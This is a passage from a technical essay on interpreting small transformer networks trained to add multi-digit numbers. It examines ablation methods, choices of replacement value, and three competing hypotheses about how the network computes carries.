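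The subcircuits of this second network behaved very differently from one another on inputs other than the four basic ones, and nobody could have known this from those four alone. Anthropic researchers describe a related danger in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish their interpretability work. A model built to imitate a network's computation can match the network closely on familiar inputs while using a different mechanism, and may then diverge from it on unfamiliar ones.

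The XOR network is a toy, and the researchers treat their results as suggestive. An adder's ten billion possible questions constrain a hypothesis far more than the XOR network's four inputs do. But an adder's inputs are separate tokens, with no digit between 4 and 5 or above 9, so researchers can't test it between or beyond its normal inputs as they can the XOR network. Once two algorithms agree on all ten billion questions, the only finer outputs left to compare are the network's scores for each possible digit, and pseudocode that returns a single digit does not specify those scores.

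## Finding out by ablation which answer digits depend on which parts

Two algorithms can give the same answer to all ten billion questions and still differ in which answer digits depend on which parts of the network. Suppose one computes a carry once and uses it for four answer digits, while the other recomputes it for each digit. Ablating a node that holds the carry should spoil four digits if the network uses the first algorithm, but only one if it uses the second. The observed result is a dependency constraint that any correct hypothesis has to satisfy.

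The researcher chooses an uninformative replacement value and a set of test questions, replaces the output of one node, and records which answer digits go wrong and in which difficulty classes. The researcher then restores that node and repeats the test on the next one, which takes 144 rounds for the five-digit adder. Quirke and colleagues used averages as replacement values and drew separate maps of the share of questions that failed, the digits affected, and the simplest class of question affected. The simplest class affected helps narrow down a node's job, because a node that matters even for questions without carries probably does part of the basic digit sum.

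The test questions need to include many cascades. The carry out of the units column affects A2 only when the tens pair sums to 9, which happens in one random question in ten. It affects A3 in one question in 100, A4 in one in 1,000 and A5 in one in 10,000. With 1,000 random questions, a researcher who removed this carry would probably see no effect on A5 and wrongly conclude that A5 does not depend on it. Quirke and colleagues used a question set with extra rare cases.

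It also helps to record how far off a wrong digit is. Kruthoff ablated the last MLP layer of small networks that add three-digit numbers, and looked at sums where only the tens pair carries. The hundreds digit was right in 14% of them and 1 too low in the other 86%. From the failure rate alone, we could conclude only that the layer matters, but the size of the error shows that the network had done everything except add the carry.

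### The table of nodes against digits

The table below collects what Quirke and colleagues report for the attention heads of their five-digit adder. A cross means that the digit depends on the head.

| Heads | Digit pair assigned to them | A5 | A4 | A3 | A2 | A1 | A0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P8.L0.H1 | Hundreds | × | × | | | | |
| P9.L0.H1 | Tens | × | × | × | | | |
| P10.L0.H1 | Units | × | × | × | × | | |
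| P11.L0.H1 | Thousands | × | | | | | |
| P11.L0.H2 | Ten-thousands | × | | | | | |
| P12.L0.H0, H1, H2 | Ten-thousands (H0, H2), thousands (H1) | | × | | | | |
| P13.L0.H0, H1, H2 | Thousands (H0, H2), hundreds (H1) | | | × | | | |
| P14.L0.H0, H1, H2 | Hundreds (H0, H2), tens (H1) | | | | × | | |
| P15.L0.H0, H1, H2 | Tens (H0, H2), units (H1) | | | | | × | |
| P16.L0.H0, H2 | Units | | | | | | × |

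There are 19 of these heads, while the main count by Quirke and colleagues is 21. They list 21 heads for a network trained on 20,000 batches and 19 for one trained on 30,000, which may explain the difference.

The crosses show that the heads at P8, P9 and P10 each contribute to several answer digits, while every head from P11 onwards contributes to only one. This sharing is a first kind of constraint, because an algorithm that computes each digit separately from the question, as the pseudocode for the one-layer adder does, cannot explain the first three rows.

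A second kind of constraint is the number of nodes available. The network must produce A5 at P11, and ablation shows that it does so with five heads and five MLP layers. A hypothesis has to fit the whole calculation of A5 into those ten nodes. This limit is loose, because nobody knows exactly how much one node can do. Quirke and Barez suggested that the single MLP layer of their one-layer adder looks up the answer digit from 60 possible combinations of inputs, though they did not test this. If an MLP layer can do that much at once, counting nodes can make an algorithm look implausible but can hardly rule it out.

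The order of positions and layers also constrains the mechanism. The last question digit, D'0, arrives at P10, so nothing that depends on the units pair can happen earlier. Ablating P10.L0.H1 damages digits that the network produces at P11 to P14, and only a layer 1 head can carry that head's result from P10 to those positions. Yet Quirke and colleagues' map of this network shows no layer 1 heads in use.

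Both observations can be true if several layer 1 heads do the same job, because removing any one of them then changes little. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) describes another five-digit adder in which ablating a layer 1 head does damage A4, A3 and A2. Whether or not the first network's heads duplicate each other, a hypothesis about that network needs a route through layer 1, even though ablating its nodes one at a time did not reveal one.

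### Where A1 gets its carry

Quirke and colleagues found the row for P10.L0.H1 most interesting. This head responds to the units pair, and ablating it damages A5, A4, A3 and A2 but not A1 or A0. We would expect A0 to be unaffected, since no carry enters the units column, but the result for A1 is surprising because a carry from the units always changes that digit.

So the network must have another source for the carry it adds to A1. The table has one candidate, P15.L0.H1, which also responds to the units pair and affects only A1. The network computes the carry from the units at least twice, once at P10 for the higher digits and again at P15 for A1.

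Suppose that ablating P10.L0.H1 makes the network treat the units in 55555+44445=100000 as producing no carry, and that the researcher supplies the correct earlier digits so that errors do not spread. A network that used this one carry result everywhere would answer 099990. A network with a second source for the tens digit, A1, would get that digit right and answer 099900. The school method works out each carry once and so predicts 099990, which means that an answer of 099900 would be evidence against it that correct sums could not provide.

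The same arrangement appears in two other rows. P9.L0.H1 responds to the tens pair and affects A5, A4 and A3, but not A2, the digit directly above that pair. P8.L0.H1 responds to the hundreds pair and affects A5 and A4, but not A3. In each case, the digit directly above the pair gets its information from a later head at its own position. Activation patching supports this for A2. Quirke and colleagues found that P14.L0.H1 works from the tens pair directly, and that the network uses the result from P10 only where it makes a difference.

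They suggest that the duplication arises during training because the network first learns to take a carry from the neighbouring pair, which is enough for most questions, and later learns the cascades by adding to what it already has. This is plausible, and it would explain why we can't predict what the network does by assuming that it computes each value only once, as a programmer would prefer.

### A regular pattern that had to appear

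Quirke and Barez ran a coarser ablation on the one-layer adder. They ablated one whole position at a time on more than 100 handwritten questions and 64 random ones, and sorted the wrong answers by which digits were wrong.

| Position ablated | Digit wrong in the largest group of failures | Answers in that group | Answers in the next largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| P11 | A5 | 47 | 7 |
| P12 | A4 | 97 | 7 |
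| P13 | A3 | 85 | 5 |
| P14 | A2 | 72 | 4 |
| P15 | A1 | 74 | 3 |
| P16 | A0 | 82 | 9 |

The count for P11 is probably smaller because A5 can only be 0 or 1, so a network that has lost all information about A5 can still output the correct digit about half the time.

Quirke and Barez took the diagonal pattern as evidence that each step calculates one answer digit. The conclusion is right, but any one-layer adder would produce this pattern, whatever algorithm it had learned. A one-layer transformer has no later head to move results between positions, so whatever the network computes at P13 can affect only the prediction it makes at P13.

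This also applies to their finding that ablating P0 to P10 does no harm. They remark that the network could have started computing the carries at P7 but does not. However, a one-layer network could not use a carry computed there. The finding that four answer digits depend on a head at P10 is informative only once a second layer makes this possible.

Their results for individual heads were not predictable in advance, and they are less consistent. In the main text, ablating the third head raises the loss on questions without carries to 3.7, so Quirke and Barez conclude that this head does the basic addition. In the appendix, the second head has this effect, with a loss of 4.7. The figures may come from two training runs, since the same job can end up in different heads in different runs. A table of nodes describes one set of trained weights and needs to be labelled as such.

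### What to put in the node's place

The choice of replacement value can add crosses to the table or remove them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network responds as if to a different question or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Only damage from deletion shows that an output depends on what the node computed.

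Zero is the simplest replacement, but it has no special meaning in the network. A head might output almost the same vector on every question, and so carry no information, while later nodes still need that vector. Zeroing the head would then break the answer and make an irrelevant node look necessary. Consistent with this, a circuit in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) needed more components to keep performing well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. But in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing parts of image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages.

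Averages keep the network closer to its usual range of activity, but, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out, they delete only information that varies across the reference inputs. A researcher might test the adder on a batch of only full cascades and take the averages from the same batch. The units pair produces a carry in every one of these questions, so the average output of P10.L0.H1 still indicates a carry. Replacing the head's output with that average would barely affect the answers, and the researcher would conclude that full cascades don't depend on the head, when they are the questions that depend on it most. Taking the averages from a mixed set of questions avoids this mistake.

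Resample ablation replaces a node's output with its output on a random input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled of the usual options, because each replacement is a set of values that occurs naturally. Resampling inserts many real values and averages their effects, while mean ablation inserts a single average value.

For P15.L0.H1, the three choices would produce different errors. If the head has one output for a carry and another for no carry, its average lies between them, and the MLP layers may treat that as either. If they treat it as no carry, A1 will be 1 too low in the 45% of random questions where the units carry. If they treat it as a carry, A1 will be 1 too high in the other 55%. Resampling gives errors in both directions, in 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5% of cases. In the other 50.5%, the random input and the original either both carry or both don't, so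 a single draw can easily miss the dependency. The effect of zero ablation depends on where zero lies relative to the two outputs.

Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant value that does the least damage. A constant holds no information about the input, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They tested this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of predicting "Mary" or "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing.

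This matters less for a table of crosses than for a ranking of nodes by importance, but it still affects how much to trust each cell. A cross is more convincing if the replacement was gentle, and a blank if it was harsh. On a network this small, it takes little work to run at least two kinds of ablation and mark the cells where the results differ.

Different replacement values can give very different results. In the 2026 version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues replaced the outputs of every node not on their map. The retained accuracy was 0.94 with averages and 0.62 with values from other inputs. The nodes missing from the map evidently still matter, since wrong information from them lowers accuracy much more than no information does.

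### Searching a whole family of networks

Different networks carry out the steps at different nodes, so Quirke and colleagues at first had to adjust their tests by hand for each network. This is slow and makes it tempting to keep adjusting until the tests pass. The automated search in the 2026 version covers 46 networks, of which 16 add, 7 subtract and 23 do both. It checks more than 30 constraints in the six-digit adder and finds the same skeleton in all 27 accurate addition and mixed networks.

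The skeleton is the set of required steps in a workable order, regardless of which nodes perform them. For example, one six-digit adder classifies the hundreds and tens pairs at P11, the thousands pair at P12, the units pair at P13 and the two highest pairs at P14, where it must output its first answer digit. Every classification is ready in time, although the order looks haphazard.

The search could in principle have failed, either by finding no node for one of the steps or by finding one only after the first answer digit was due. But some of the requirements hold for any accurate adder. Any network that always gets the first answer digit right must read every pair by the time that digit is due, so finding a head that reads the thousands pair early enough, and whose ablation damages higher digits, shows only that the network can add. The requirement that a head's outputs fall into the three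 clusters expected of ST is much more specific to the proposed algorithm, and a few requirements like that are stronger evidence for it than many that any accurate adder would meet.

Searching for nodes that fit a description is also a poor way to find nodes that don't. The six-digit adder has a second node that classifies the tens pair, along with several that compute simple carries, all of which Quirke and colleagues call redundant. A network could contain the whole skeleton and still rely on something else for part of its accuracy. Larger networks also offer more chances of an accidental match. The 15-digit adder uses 93 heads, compared with 22 in one of the five-digit adders.

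Baselines would show how much evidence the agreement provides. Li and Subramani (2026) used two in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of five language models and six tasks, one of them addition. They compared the damage from ablating a task's circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of other components, matched in number and type. For most tasks, including addition, ablating the circuit did more damage. They then ablated the circuits of the other tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage on average than ablating another task's with one of their two methods for finding circuits, and 5.4 points more with the other. The circuits were necessary, but they consisted mostly of parts that every task needed.

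The node-by-digit table includes a comparison of this second kind, because the undamaged digits serve as controls. If P10.L0.H1 were important only to the network in general, ablating it should have lowered accuracy on A1 and A0 too. Quirke and colleagues also kept a random set of nodes instead of the ones on their map, and the retained accuracy fell to 0.00. This is good evidence that the network needs the nodes on the map, but it does not show that the search would have rejected a wrong algorithm.

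To test that, researchers could run the same search on networks that should not contain the skeleton. Two obvious choices are an untrained network and the one-layer adder, which can't resolve long cascades. They could also search the accurate networks for decoy steps, such as a node that sorts pairs into sums below 8, exactly 8 and above 8, a division that is useless for addition. If the search found nodes for the decoys almost as often as for the real steps, its success in all 27 networks would be weak evidence for the algorithm.

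## Three hypotheses about one adding network

Quirke and colleagues describe this algorithm for the five-digit adder in appendices to the two 2024 versions of their paper, along with the two they had abandoned and their reasons. All three algorithms add correctly, but the evidence from inside the network is weaker against the first hypothesis than they thought, and stronger against the second.

### Hypothesis 1: separate values for carries and nines

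The first hypothesis builds on a hackathon paper, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (Quirke, 2023), which split the work on each column into three tasks: add the two digits, check whether they force a carry, and check whether they sum to 9. These tasks became SA, SC and SS. Quirke found them by thinking about addition, before running any experiments, and claimed without proof that any other set of tasks would be fundamentally equivalent.

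Quirke and Barez used the three tasks to explain the one-layer network. From the equals sign onwards, that network's heads attend to one digit pair after another, starting with the highest, so a plot of their attention looks like a staircase. The two-layer adder has a similar staircase, and Quirke and colleagues took this as a sign that it used the same three operations. In Hypothesis 1, the staircase still finishes each answer digit, and the earlier positions work out what happens when a carry meets a 9. The published formulas omit the "mod 10", which they need whenever a carry reaches a 9:

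- A<sub>0</sub> = SA<sub>0</sub>
- A<sub>1</sub> = (SA<sub>1</sub> + SC<sub>0</sub>) mod 10
- A<sub>2</sub> = (SA<sub>2</sub> + (SC<sub>1</sub> or (SS<sub>1</sub> and SC<sub>0</sub>))) mod 10
- A<sub>3</sub> = (SA<sub>3</sub> + (SC<sub>2</sub> or (SS<sub>2</sub> and SC<sub>1</sub>) or (SS<sub>2</sub> and SS<sub>1</sub> and SC<sub>0</sub>))) mod 10
- A<sub>4</sub> follows the same pattern, with four terms for the carry
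- A<sub>5</sub> = SC<sub>4</sub> or (SS<sub>4</sub> and SC<sub>3</sub>) or (SS<sub>4</sub> and SS<sub>3</sub> and SC<sub>2</sub>) or (SS<sub>4</sub> and SS<sub>3</sub> and SS<sub>2</sub> and SC<sub>1</sub>) or (SS<sub>4</sub> and SS<sub>3</sub> and SS<sub>2</sub> and SS<sub>1</sub> and SC<sub>0</sub>)

Each term describes one place where a carry could start and the run of 9s it would have to pass through. In 555+445, the first two terms for A<sub>3</sub> are 0. The third is 1, because the units produce a carry and the tens and hundreds pairs both sum to 9. The formulas therefore give the correct answer, 001000, as they do for every other question.

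Quirke and colleagues gave up Hypothesis 1 because their intuition was that positions 8 to 11 do not have enough useful nodes to calculate A5 this way. They did not publish a count, but one could compare the number of values needed with the number of heads available. The formula for A5 uses nine different values, SC<sub>0</sub> to SC<sub>4</sub> and SS<sub>1</sub> to SS<sub>4</sub>, and ablation found only five heads in use at those positions. If every value needed its own head, the network would be four heads short.

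But SC and SS for the same pair do not need separate heads, because no sum can be both exactly 9 and at least 10. Together they take only three values, and these are the three values of ST:

| Sum of the pair | SC | SS | ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 9 | 0 | 1 | U |
| 10 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A head whose output can take three values can therefore supply both SC and SS, and five such heads are enough for A5. Quirke and Barez had already described a head like this, the second head of the one-layer network. They say it calculates SC and SS for the same pair, and note that at most one of the two can be true.

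The formula for A5 can also be shortened by taking out common factors:

A<sub>5</sub> = SC<sub>4</sub> or (SS<sub>4</sub> and (SC<sub>3</sub> or (SS<sub>3</sub> and (SC<sub>2</sub> or (SS<sub>2</sub> and (SC<sub>1</sub> or (SS<sub>1</sub> and SC<sub>0</sub>)))))))

Every level of this formula has the form "SC<sub>n</sub> or (SS<sub>n</sub> and the carry from below)", which is TriAdd(ST<sub>n</sub>, carry from below) in different notation. So if one head holds both values for a pair, Hypothesis 1 becomes the calculation that Quirke and colleagues later accepted, and a shortage of nodes can't rule out one without ruling out the other.

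Ablation does count against a narrower version of Hypothesis 1, in which SC and SS are in separate heads, because that version needs two heads for each of the four upper pairs by P11 and only one head per pair is in use there. Redundancy could still be hiding a second head, though. PCA doesn't help test the broader version, because a head that represented SC along one direction and SS along another would produce three clusters, just as a head that computes ST would.

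The remaining gap, mentioned earlier, is that Hypothesis 1 assigns no particular nodes to the cascades. This is a good reason to replace it with a more specific hypothesis, but it doesn't show that Hypothesis 1 is false.

### Hypothesis 2: one running total for each pair

For their second attempt, Quirke and colleagues looked for a way to fit more into each node. They proposed that the network stores the plain sum of each pair, a number from 0 to 18. Write T<sub>n</sub> for this sum and R<sub>n</sub> for the same sum with any incoming carry added. Then:

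- R<sub>0</sub> = T<sub>0</sub>
- R<sub>n</sub> = T<sub>n</sub> + 1 if R<sub>n−1</sub> is 10 or more, and T<sub>n</sub> otherwise
- A<sub>n</sub> = R<sub>n</sub> mod 10, for n from 0 to 4
- A<sub>5</sub> = 1 if R<sub>4</sub> is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

This is the method taught in school. For 555+445, the values of T from the units upwards are 10, 9, 9, 0 and 0, and the values of R are 10, 10, 10, 1 and 0. The last digits of the R values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and A5 is 0, so the answer is again 001000.

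The hypothesis is attractive because a single number, T, holds everything the network needs from each pair. T mod 10 is SA, and T also determines whether the pair produces a carry and whether it sums to 9. The network would need to read each pair only once and would have every answer digit worked out by P11. Quirke and colleagues call the hypothesis "feasible, elegant and compact", and add that it reflects human values for good code.

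The following table shows the published map from the calculation of A5 and A4 to nodes, with two slips corrected. The original labels the P10 result as the tens total, although the formula beside it gives the hundreds total, and its formula for A4 ends with an extra division by 10 that would make A4 always 0.

| Step | Nodes |
|---|---|
| T<sub>2</sub> | P8.L0.H1 and P8.L0.MLP |
| T<sub>1</sub> | P9.L0.H1 and P9.L0.MLP |
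| R<sub>2</sub>, from T<sub>2</sub>, T<sub>1</sub> and the units pair | P10.L0.H1 and P10.L0.MLP |
| R<sub>3</sub> | P11.L0.H1 |
| T<sub>4</sub> | P11.L0.H2 |
| The carry from R<sub>3</sub> | P11.L0.MLP |
| A<sub>5</sub> | P11.L1.MLP |
| R<sub>4</sub> | P12.L0.H0 |
| A<sub>4</sub> | P12.L0.MLP |

The map uses six heads and assigns no role to the other 13. Quirke and colleagues acknowledged that the network needs nodes that this hypothesis does not use. That alone might not refute the hypothesis, because a network that had worked out all the digits by P11 would still need later heads to copy each digit to the position where it is due. But the experiments showed that the network still adds digit pairs along the staircase, which would be pointless if it already had the totals.

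The ablation results refute Hypothesis 2 more directly. If the network has all the digits by P11, it must have read the units pair by then, and the only head in use that reads it that early is P10.L0.H1. Ablating this head should therefore make A0 wrong on most questions, but A0 stays correct. Similarly, ablating P9.L0.H1 does not affect the tens digit, A1, and ablating P8.L0.H1 does not affect the hundreds digit, A2. These early heads affect only higher digits, so they seem to supply only carries.

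A patching experiment could sharpen the contrast by running the network on 00060+00060=000120 and replacing the output of P9.L0.H1 with its output on 00070+00080=000150. The tens digits sum to 12 in the first question and 15 in the second. Under Hypothesis 2, the head passes on the total, so A1 should change from 2 to 5. If the head passes on only whether there is a carry, nothing should change, because both sums produce a carry. The ablation result already suggests that nothing would change.

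Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network adds the same digits twice because it learns the staircase early in training, and training does not reward compactness once the answers are right. A0 is also not needed at P11, when only A5 is due. Quirke's estimates from 2023 make this explanation plausible. Adding the two digits gives the right answer in an upper column about half the time, accounting for a carry from the next pair down adds another 45 percentage points, and cascades make up only the last 5. Training did include weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so favours compactness to some degree, but evidently not enough to remove the staircase.

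In 2023, Quirke assumed that the network's algorithm would be very simple and efficient, and that people could work it out by intuition. Hypothesis 2 follows from this assumption. Of the three hypotheses, it probably has the best-designed algorithm, and the evidence contradicts it most clearly.

### Hypothesis 3: only what the carry needs

In the third hypothesis, the early heads keep less information. For each pair they record only ST (carry, no carry or undecided), and the staircase heads later read the digits again to work out SA. The table gives the pseudo-code that Quirke and colleagues published for one trained network, rewritten in the notation used here, with the values it produces for 555+445.

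| Step | Nodes | Value for 555+445 |
|---|---|---|
| ST<sub>2</sub> | P8.L0.H1 and P8.L0.MLP | U |
| ST<sub>1</sub> | P9.L0.H1 and P9.L0.MLP | U |
| SV<sub>1</sub> = TriAdd(ST<sub>1</sub>, ST<sub>0</sub>) | P10.L0.H1 and P10.L0.MLP | 1 |
| SV<sub>3</sub> = TriAdd(ST<sub>3</sub>, TriAdd(ST<sub>2</sub>, SV<sub>1</sub>)) | P11.L0.H1 | 0 |
| ST<sub>4</sub> | P11.L0.H2 | 0 |
| SV<sub>4</sub> = TriAdd(ST<sub>4</sub>, SV<sub>3</sub>) | P11.L0.MLP | 0 |
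| A<sub>5</sub> = SV<sub>4</sub> | P11.L1.MLP | 0 |
| SA<sub>4</sub> | P12.L0.H0 and H2 | 0 |
| SV<sub>3</sub>, calculated again | P12.L0.H1 | 0 |
| A<sub>4</sub> = (SA<sub>4</sub> + SV<sub>3</sub>) mod 10 | P12.L0.MLP and P12.L1.MLP | 0 |
| SA<sub>3</sub> | P13.L0.H0 and H2 | 0 |
| SV<sub>2</sub> = TriAdd(ST<sub>2</sub>, SV<sub>1</sub>) | P13.L0.H1 | 1 |
| A<sub>3</sub> = (SA<sub>3</sub> + SV<sub>2</sub>) mod 10 | P13.L0.MLP and P13.L1.MLP | 1 |
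| SA<sub>2</sub> | P14.L0.H0 and H2 | 9 |
| SV<sub>1</sub>, from the tens pair and the result at P10 | P14.L0.H1 | 1 |
| A<sub>2</sub> = (SA<sub>2</sub> + SV<sub>1</sub>) mod 10 | P14.L0.MLP and P14.L1.MLP | 0 |
| SA<sub>1</sub> | P15.L0.H0 and H2 | 9 |
| SC<sub>0</sub> | P15.L0.H1 | 1 |
| A<sub>1</sub> = (SA<sub>1</sub> + SC<sub>0</sub>) mod 10 | P15.L0.MLP and P15.L1.MLP | 0 |
| A<sub>0</sub> = SA<sub>0</sub> | P16.L0.H0 and H2, P16.L0.MLP and P16.L1.MLP | 0 |

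In the first seven rows, five heads and five MLP layers calculate A5, and these are the same ten nodes that ablation found. The result at P10 goes into A5, A4, A3 and A2 but not A1 or A0, which matches the most distinctive row of the node-by-digit table. PCA also found three clusters in the outputs of seven heads: the four that Quirke and colleagues had assigned a plain ST step (P8.L0.H1, P9.L0.H1, P11.L0.H2 and P14.L0.H1) and three that they had assigned a step using TriAdd (P11.L0.H1, P12.L0.H1 and P13.L0.H1).

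This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Quirke and colleagues built the pseudo-code to fit. They describe deriving it iteratively, by matching experimental results to mathematical operations. If they shaped the calculation of A5 to use ten nodes, it could not have failed a test of whether it uses ten. Their patching experiments are better evidence, because the researchers started with a specific claim about a head and then tried to confirm it. They report results consistent with Hypothesis 3 for every node they tested.

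The pseudo-code also has two problems if we take it literally. It calculates ST<sub>2</sub> at P8 and uses it for A3, so ablating P8.L0.H1 should sometimes make A3 wrong, but it doesn't. This is easy to repair, because P13.L0.H1 attends to the hundreds pair and could calculate ST<sub>2</sub> again.

The second problem is that, in the pseudo-code, A2 uses SV<sub>1</sub> when the tens pair sums to 9, and the SV<sub>1</sub> calculated at P10 depends on the ST<sub>1</sub> calculated at P9. Ablating P9.L0.H1 should therefore damage A2 on some of these questions, but again it doesn't. The hypothesis could be repaired by having P10 pass on only the carry from the units, which P14.L0.H1 would then combine with the tens pair it reads directly. The patching result for P10.L0.H1 fits this version, since that head is described as responding to the units pair.

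Neither repair changes a single answer digit, so no amount of output testing would have shown that they were needed.

### Two values or three

The data also don't determine how some nodes represent a carry. The PCA plots for P10.L0.H1 and P15.L0.H1, two heads that read the units pair, could each show two values or three, though the caption gives two. Quirke and colleagues kept a three-valued result at P10 and a two-valued one at P15.

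The answers can't show whether a head distinguishes a units pair that sums to 9 from one that sums to 3, because the two pairs have the same effect either way. Comparing the head's outputs directly would be more useful. If the outputs for sums of 8 and 9 differ much more than those for sums of 7 and 8, the head probably has three values.

The upper pairs do not have this freedom, because the network must distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 9 somewhere to get cascades right. Finding three clusters at P8.L0.H1 therefore supports the claim that this head makes the distinction for the hundreds pair.

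The three clusters at P11.L0.H1, P12.L0.H1 and P13.L0.H1 are harder to interpret. In the pseudo-code, these heads produce a resolved carry, which is always 0 or 1 under the 2026 definition of TriAdd and should give two clusters. We would expect three clusters if each head only computed ST for its own pair and left the combining to a later node. The patching result for P11.L0.H1 also fits this explanation, since it covers only the thousands pair, although in the pseudo-code this head combines four pairs. Whether a head in layer 0 could receive the earlier results at all is a separate question that depends on the routes through the network.

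### The order in which TriAdd combines the pairs

The definition of TriAdd changed between versions of the paper. The July 2024 version gives an equation and a table of the nine possible cases, but the equation and table disagree in two cases. The 2026 definition agrees with the equation in one of those two cases and with the table in the other.

| Higher pair | Lower pair | 2024 equation | 2024 table | 2026 definition |
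|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | U | 0 |
| U | U | 0 | U | U |

These differences determine the order in which an algorithm can combine the pairs. In 555+445, the thousands digit depends on the hundreds, tens and units pairs, whose ST values are U, U and 1.

| | From the units upward | From the hundreds downward |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 equation | TriAdd(U, TriAdd(U, 1)) = TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | TriAdd(TriAdd(U, U), 1) = TriAdd(0, 1) = 0 |
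| 2026 definition | TriAdd(U, TriAdd(U, 1)) = TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | TriAdd(TriAdd(U, U), 1) = TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 |
| Correct carry | 1 | 1 |

Under the 2024 equation, working downward gives 000000 instead of 001000. The equation turns two undecided pairs into a definite "no carry" before the units are considered, so the carry from the units can't change the result. Because the equation never returns U, the first two pairs always determine the result when the algorithm works downward, and the lower pairs have no effect. This is the same carry rule as the one-layer network's, and it gives the same wrong answers on long cascades.

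The 2024 table fails in the opposite direction. In 505+405=910, the hundreds pair is undecided, the tens pair produces no carry, and the units pair produces one. Applied from the hundreds down, the table gives U for the first two pairs and then 1 when the carry arrives from the units. The tens pair should have stopped that carry, but the table lets it through, and the answer is 1910.

The published pseudo-code works from the units upward, so it gets the right answers with both versions from 2024 as long as it treats a final U as no carry. A program that used the equation and worked downward would get about 13,500 of every million random sums wrong, so the Python test would have exposed the errors instead of passing.

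There are 14 ways to bracket five pairs without changing their order. The 2026 definition is associative, so all 14 give the correct A5 on every question, provided the units pair enters as 0 or 1. Under the 2024 equation, only the bracketing that works strictly upward from the units gives the correct A5 on every question.

Anyone who relied on the 2024 equation could use the network's correct answers to argue that it must combine the pairs from the units upward, but that argument would depend entirely on a flaw in the equation. The corrected equation predicts the same outputs for every order, so the outputs can't show which order the network uses.

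Intermediate values can still reveal the order in which the network combines the pairs. Suppose the hundreds pair is 7+5, which produces a carry, and the tens pair is 2+1, which does not. If the network combines these two pairs before it uses the units, some node should hold the combined value, 1. If it works upward, it should first combine the tens pair with the units, giving 0. A researcher could keep the tens pair fixed, change the hundreds pair, and look for a node whose output changes only when one of these orders requires it to. The patching result for P9.L0.H1 involves only the tens pair, which suggests that this head does not combine anything, but the result does not show what the later nodes do.

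The table below sets the three hypotheses against the questions that a complete hypothesis has to answer.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match every answer digit? | Yes | Yes | Yes; under the 2024 equation, only when it combines pairs from the units upward |
| Does it respect the dependencies found by ablation? | Too vague to tell, since it assigns no nodes to the cascades | No; the early heads do not affect the answer digits in their own columns | Yes, if the heads at P13 and P14 read their own pairs again |
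| Can the parts compute what it assigns to them, and do they? | They have room if one head holds both SC and SS, but there are no assignments to test | No; the later heads add digits that should already have been added | Partly supported by PCA and patching; the routes between nodes still need checking |
| What happened to it | Dropped on an intuition about the number of nodes, which does not hold up | Dropped because experiments contradicted it | Kept, although in 2026 Quirke and colleagues found nodes missing from one of their maps |

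## Checking that each part computes what the hypothesis says

Hypothesis 3 adds correctly and, after two small repairs, is consistent with the ablation results. It also assigns a value to each node, but some nodes could not compute their value in the way it describes. We can find these nodes by checking the pseudo-code against the wiring of a transformer, without running any experiments.

### What can reach each node

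Results from layer 0 can move between positions only through a head in layer 1 or above. Several steps in the pseudo-code break this rule. For example, P10.L0.H1 and its MLP layer are supposed to produce SV<sub>1</sub> by combining ST<sub>0</sub> with the ST<sub>1</sub> that layer 0 computed at P9, but neither can access that ST<sub>1</sub>.

P11.L0.H1 is supposed to use two results it can't access, ST<sub>2</sub> from P8 and SV<sub>1</sub> from P10. The H1 heads at P12, P13 and P14 have the same problem, so five of the network's 19 heads can't do their step as written.

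The network could get around this in two ways. A head could read all the digits it needs directly and ignore the earlier results. But ablating the heads at P8, P9 and P10 damages A5, so the heads at P11 don't do that. The network could also use the answer digits it has already written, since they are tokens too. For example, if the top pair sums to 9 and A5 is 1, a carry must have come from the lower digits, so A4 is 0. This can't help with A5, because at P11 the network has not yet written any answer digits.

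### The claims and the findings

Quirke and colleagues published a table that lists a claim about each head they patched and the result of patching it. The comparison below covers the heads that handle carries.

| Head | Value in the pseudo-code | Pairs that value depends on | Pairs the head responds to, by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| P8.L0.H1 | ST<sub>2</sub> | Hundreds | Hundreds |
| P9.L0.H1 | ST<sub>1</sub> | Tens | Tens |
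| P10.L0.H1 | SV<sub>1</sub> | Tens, units | Units |
| P11.L0.H1 | SV<sub>3</sub> | Thousands, hundreds, tens, units | Thousands |
| P11.L0.H2 | ST<sub>4</sub> | Ten-thousands | Ten-thousands |
| P12.L0.H1 | SV<sub>3</sub> | Thousands, hundreds, tens, units | Not listed |
| P13.L0.H1 | SV<sub>2</sub> | Hundreds, tens, units | Not listed |
| P14.L0.H1 | SV<sub>1</sub> | Tens, units | Tens, plus the result from P10 where it matters |
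| P15.L0.H1 | SC<sub>0</sub> | Units | Units |

The findings match the claims for the heads that compute SA, and for every head in this table whose value depends on a single pair. They don't fully match the claims for P10.L0.H1 and P11.L0.H1. Quirke and colleagues count these results as consistent with Hypothesis 3. That is true only in the weak sense that the units pair is one of the inputs to SV<sub>1</sub>, because a head that responds only to the units pair can't hold SV<sub>1</sub>.

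The finding for P14.L0.H1 describes something that a layer 0 head cannot do. The patching experiment replaced the head's output and measured the effect on A2, at the end of the network. A2 would change in the same way if the head supplied only the tens pair's carry and a later node at P14 combined that carry with the result from P10.

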